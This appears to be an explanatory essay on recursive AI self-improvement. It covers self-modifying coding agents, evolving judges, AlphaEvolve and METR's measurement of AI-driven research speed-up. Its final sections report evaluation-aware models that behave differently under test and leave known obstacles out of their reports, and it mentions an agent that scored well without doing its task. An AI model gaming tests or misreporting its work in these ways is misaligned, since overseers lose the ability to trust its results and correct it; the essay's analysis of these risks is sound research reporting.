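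A coding agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code that controls how the model works, such as which instructions it receives and which tools it can use. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then went through this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A high score raises an agent's chance of becoming a parent, and having many children already lowers it.
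2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. Otherwise it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents, it attempts another 140, making 200 in total.
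6. The new agent joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

In a simplified version of parent selection, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 10, and an agent that scores 30% and has none gets a weight of 30, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

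This acceptance rule keeps almost anything that still works. A false acceptance does little harm when the system can always return to another branch of the archive, which an asexual lineage cannot do.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's team, but not to those of the best commercial agents.

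These scores depend a good deal on luck. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average can easily score from 28% to 52% on a sample of 60, and the agent at the top of a list of 80 is usually there partly by chance. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The best agent's score fell for the same reason that published effects shrink when other researchers repeat the studies.

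Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. In one version, the first agent wrote all the changes instead of its improved descendants. Scores rose early on, but the gains then tapered off. This is the most important result for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the agents became better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs. The other version had no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their line went on to outscore all its predecessors.

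The improvements mostly carried over to other settings:

| Agent tested on | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The evolved agent had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the search, so the first row shows that its tools also helped a newer model. The last row is weak evidence because a gain of 4.5 points on 200 tasks is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

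The agents learned to use the language model better but couldn't change the model itself. They also couldn't edit the human-written rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the benchmark stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues would like such a system to retrain its own model one day, but left this out because it would take too much computation. Even without retraining, a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

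Lenski's *E. coli* go through 80 generations in about 12 days, so the agents had no advantage in speed. Each generation of agents consisted of one new agent, while a generation of the bacteria has hundreds of millions of cells. The agents' advantage was that a language model proposed the changes after reading its own error logs.

### What the benchmark rewarded

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation of its own changes can only be as reliable as its benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be reliable because people had checked that its 500 tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An agent could therefore fix every bug properly and still fail about one task in six. Leading models had also seen some of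 the tasks during training.

The tests also pass work that they shouldn't. On the coding benchmark that Reed described, maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass, according to METR's *Notes*, short updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If the same proportion held for the Darwin Gödel Machine, its rise from 20% to 50% would be a rise from 10% to 25% by the maintainers' standard, which is still a large gain. But the rejected share may grow during a search that selects for passing the tests. In one run, an agent scored well without doing the task.

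### Letting the judges evolve

Many tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no answer key and therefore no benchmark. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by evolving the judges along with the agents. The name comes from Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis.

Their program builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to develop as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on the combined success rate of the agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants 40 of 200, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants 120 of 240. A has the better score, but the combined rate is 27% for A's branch and 48% for B's, so the system will probably build on B.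 The system therefore selects for evolvability, much as Barnett and colleagues did with lineages of bacteria.

A theorem links the Huxley version to Schmidhuber's original design. If the test never changed and the system knew each branch's combined rate exactly, choosing by that rate would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. In practice the system can only estimate these rates from a limited number of trials.

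Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. During each epoch, one fixed judge grades all the agents while the system develops rival judges. It scores the rivals on separate cases with known verdicts, such as proofs that human experts have graded. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on those cases. The system then deletes every score that the old judge influenced, because scores from different judges can't be compared.

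To make a lucky winner less likely, this system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the success rates consistent with each candidate's results. A candidate that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials gets about 45%, while one that succeeds in 60 of 80 gets about 66%, although both succeeded three quarters of the time.

The system can still replace a judge with a worse one, because it compares estimated scores. If every estimate is within η of the judge's true score, the winner can be up to 2η worse than the best candidate. With an error of 3 points, the new judge could be 6 points worse than the old one. These losses can't add up over repeated replacements if earlier judges remain candidates, because each winner is at most 2η worse than the best of them.

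The results are best where an outside test also exists. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed tests. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra. The percentages fit 92 and 84 successes in 112 attempts each. If those were the counts, the difference is little more than one standard error, so the gain may be partly luck.

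The evidence is weaker for tasks without an answer key. The evolved proof writer got an average grade of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed program for Olympiad problems. But it earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%), and one of the three graders had evolved alongside it. Without that grader, the evolved proof writer averaged 4.03 and the human-designed program 4.08.

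A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the evolved writers and 21.8% of those by the baseline writer, but no human reviewers saw the papers. AI reviewers can also favor AI-written papers. One from the fixed-test system accepted them 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new judges for rejecting AI papers that the previous judge had accepted, but they had to know about the bias to design this reward.

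Unlike Van Valen's species, which contend only with one another, these judges have to agree with a fixed set of outside verdicts. The system therefore still relies on external ground truth, though it affects the agents only through the judges.

### Exact checks and measured speed

Other systems work on problems with tests that are hard to cheat on. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. A person must first write a program that can score any proposed solution. Gemini language models then propose edits to a piece of code, the scoring program runs each new version, and an archive of earlier versions provides starting points for more edits.

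The measured gains were useful but small. Google reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of its data centres' computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. An AI system had therefore sped up the development of its own successor. Ten rounds that each saved 1% would cut training time by less than 10%.

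AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Since Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery, the best method that also works on larger matrices, by treating them as blocks, had needed 49. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of 1,024×1,024 matrices, the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas, so it doesn't need a statistical test.

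Lean, the proof checker described earlier, gives the same certainty for a much wider range of questions. Agents that write proofs in Lean are a middle case between a Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They find proofs by trial and error, and developers can train them on which attempts pass. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned this way, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, AI systems were producing Lean proofs in research mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge wrote with Claude.

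Lean almost never accepts a false theorem, but it can accept a badly written one. If someone translating a problem into Lean accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Even with Lean, developers need a noisy test to find out whether training has improved the agent.

Proofs can do more for ordinary software. An agent that rewrites a subroutine could prove that the new version always gives the same output as the old one, and then time both. The proof would rule out one kind of harmful change, and the timing would show whether the new version was faster. Schmidhuber's own example of a faster subroutine is similar, but it requires a proof that the switch is worthwhile instead of a timing test. When AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips, the new design also had to pass a check that it still calculated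 correctly. The method doesn't work for most changes to a language model, since nobody can write down exactly what the model is supposed to output.

### METR's study of Anthropic

None of these programs improves the language model it is built on. AI companies improve the models. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI had sped up this work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and staff interviews.

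METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

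Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

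METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called this figure very uncertain. The models worked mostly as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If 55% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the company would work only about twice as fast.

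Other measures also give smaller numbers than the polls. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

### Objections to the study

Computing power is the most obvious rival explanation, since AI models also improve when companies train them on more chips. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company could speed up its research by giving each researcher more of them, without any help from AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record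 in August 2026, and that OpenAI said this coincided with both more use of its coding agents and more available computing power, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistants run on chips. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI the most used more than $7,000 worth of its output a day at customer prices. A company that buys more chips to run more agents is turning computing power into research labour, so it isn't obvious whether to credit the computing power or the labour.

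METR itself pointed out other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at everything else. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

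Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

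So readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with a normal scientific paper. There are some reasons to trust it. METR accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and let it use their models for free. In May, METR (2026) also concluded that one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports didn't adequately support its claims about AI research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. Mowshowitz also says METR's researchers didn't expect this result, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

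### How strong the feedback is

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to cause further improvements that are at least as large. If AI assistants doubled the speed of a company's research once and then never got better, its progress would stay at twice the old pace.

Suppose every unit of progress in AI leads to r further units by making research faster. Those lead to r² more, and so on, so one unit of progress from outside the loop, such as a new factory full of chips, produces

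1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

units in total. With r = 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of everything that people put in. With r = 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress would continue even if people stopped adding chips and researchers. In the growth equation with AI doing a share a of the research, r corresponds to a/(1 − φ), so the threshold is the same as before.

In steady growth, r is also the share of current progress that comes from the loop, so we can estimate it roughly from METR's figures. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40%. The table shows the same calculation for the ends of METR's range.

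| Speed compared with the earlier rate | Share of progress that comes from AI (r) | How many times stronger the loop must get to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 5.4 |
| 2 times | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 53% | 1.9 |

Ramez Naam compared benchmark forecasts with the companies' own data on AI use, and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures its strength in roughly this way, his estimate agrees with METR's lowest figure but not its central one. Some of the difference might arise because Naam gives more weight to how slowly the length of the research tasks that AI can complete has grown inside OpenAI, while METR gives more weight to benchmark scores.

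The calculation is crude. It assumes that growth has settled, but AI assistance was still increasing during 2026, so the current rate may be a temporary peak or a step toward a higher one. The earlier rate probably also reflected some AI help, which would make the true r higher. An error in METR's 80% figure would change every row.

The calculation also doesn't show whether r will rise or fall, which matters more than its present value. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this question in a METR note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper that warned about bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

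By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, and agents were doing more at most stages of research. They still rarely did high-level planning, so planning might be a bottleneck. Help Net Security reports that hard-to-automate tasks could constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

### When the model recognises the test

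OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did not rate the model at the next level, "Critical", which covered fully automated AI research, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

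*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes findings from the card that are worse for anyone who relies on tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. METR's researchers compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models from several companies were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a test's environment looked fake.

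A capable AI model may recognize a test and behave differently to pass it, which bacteria and chemical reactions can't do. Drug trials have a similar problem, since patients who know they are getting the real medicine often report feeling better. Researchers deal with it by not telling patients which treatment they are getting, but it is harder to hide a test from a model that can look for clues. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, developers could accept a harmful change even after repeating the test many times.

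Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than of capability. A model can pretend to be honest during a test, but it can't solve a hard programming task by pretending, unless the test is faulty. A developer who keeps changes because they pass tests can therefore be fairly confident that a model has become more capable but unsure whether it has become less trustworthy.

### What the direct evidence can replace

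The claim that testing can improve an AI system no longer depends on the analogy with evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept changes that nobody had proved useful, and the best of its agents got better at programming. Because the system is itself software, the objection that bacteria and scientists are too unlike software does not apply.

There is still little direct evidence that testing is enough for an AI system to keep improving itself. Eighty rounds with a fixed model can't show whether improvement would continue for 8,000. Anthropic's models have improved for years, but people still direct the research, so their progress is evidence of what humans and AI can do together. Evolution and science are the only long-running examples of improvement without proof, so they still matter here, as do the conditions that made them possible.

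Measurements of how much a better AI model speeds up work on the next one are better evidence about an intelligence explosion than the precedents of biological evolution and experimental science. METR's data can, at least in principle, show the size of that speedup, which fossils and citation counts can't. Estimates of how strong this feedback loop would need to be to cause an intelligence explosion range from two to ten times its current strength. Researchers could narrow that range if Anthropic and its rivals published how quickly their unreleased models were improving and how much computing power they had spent on experiments.
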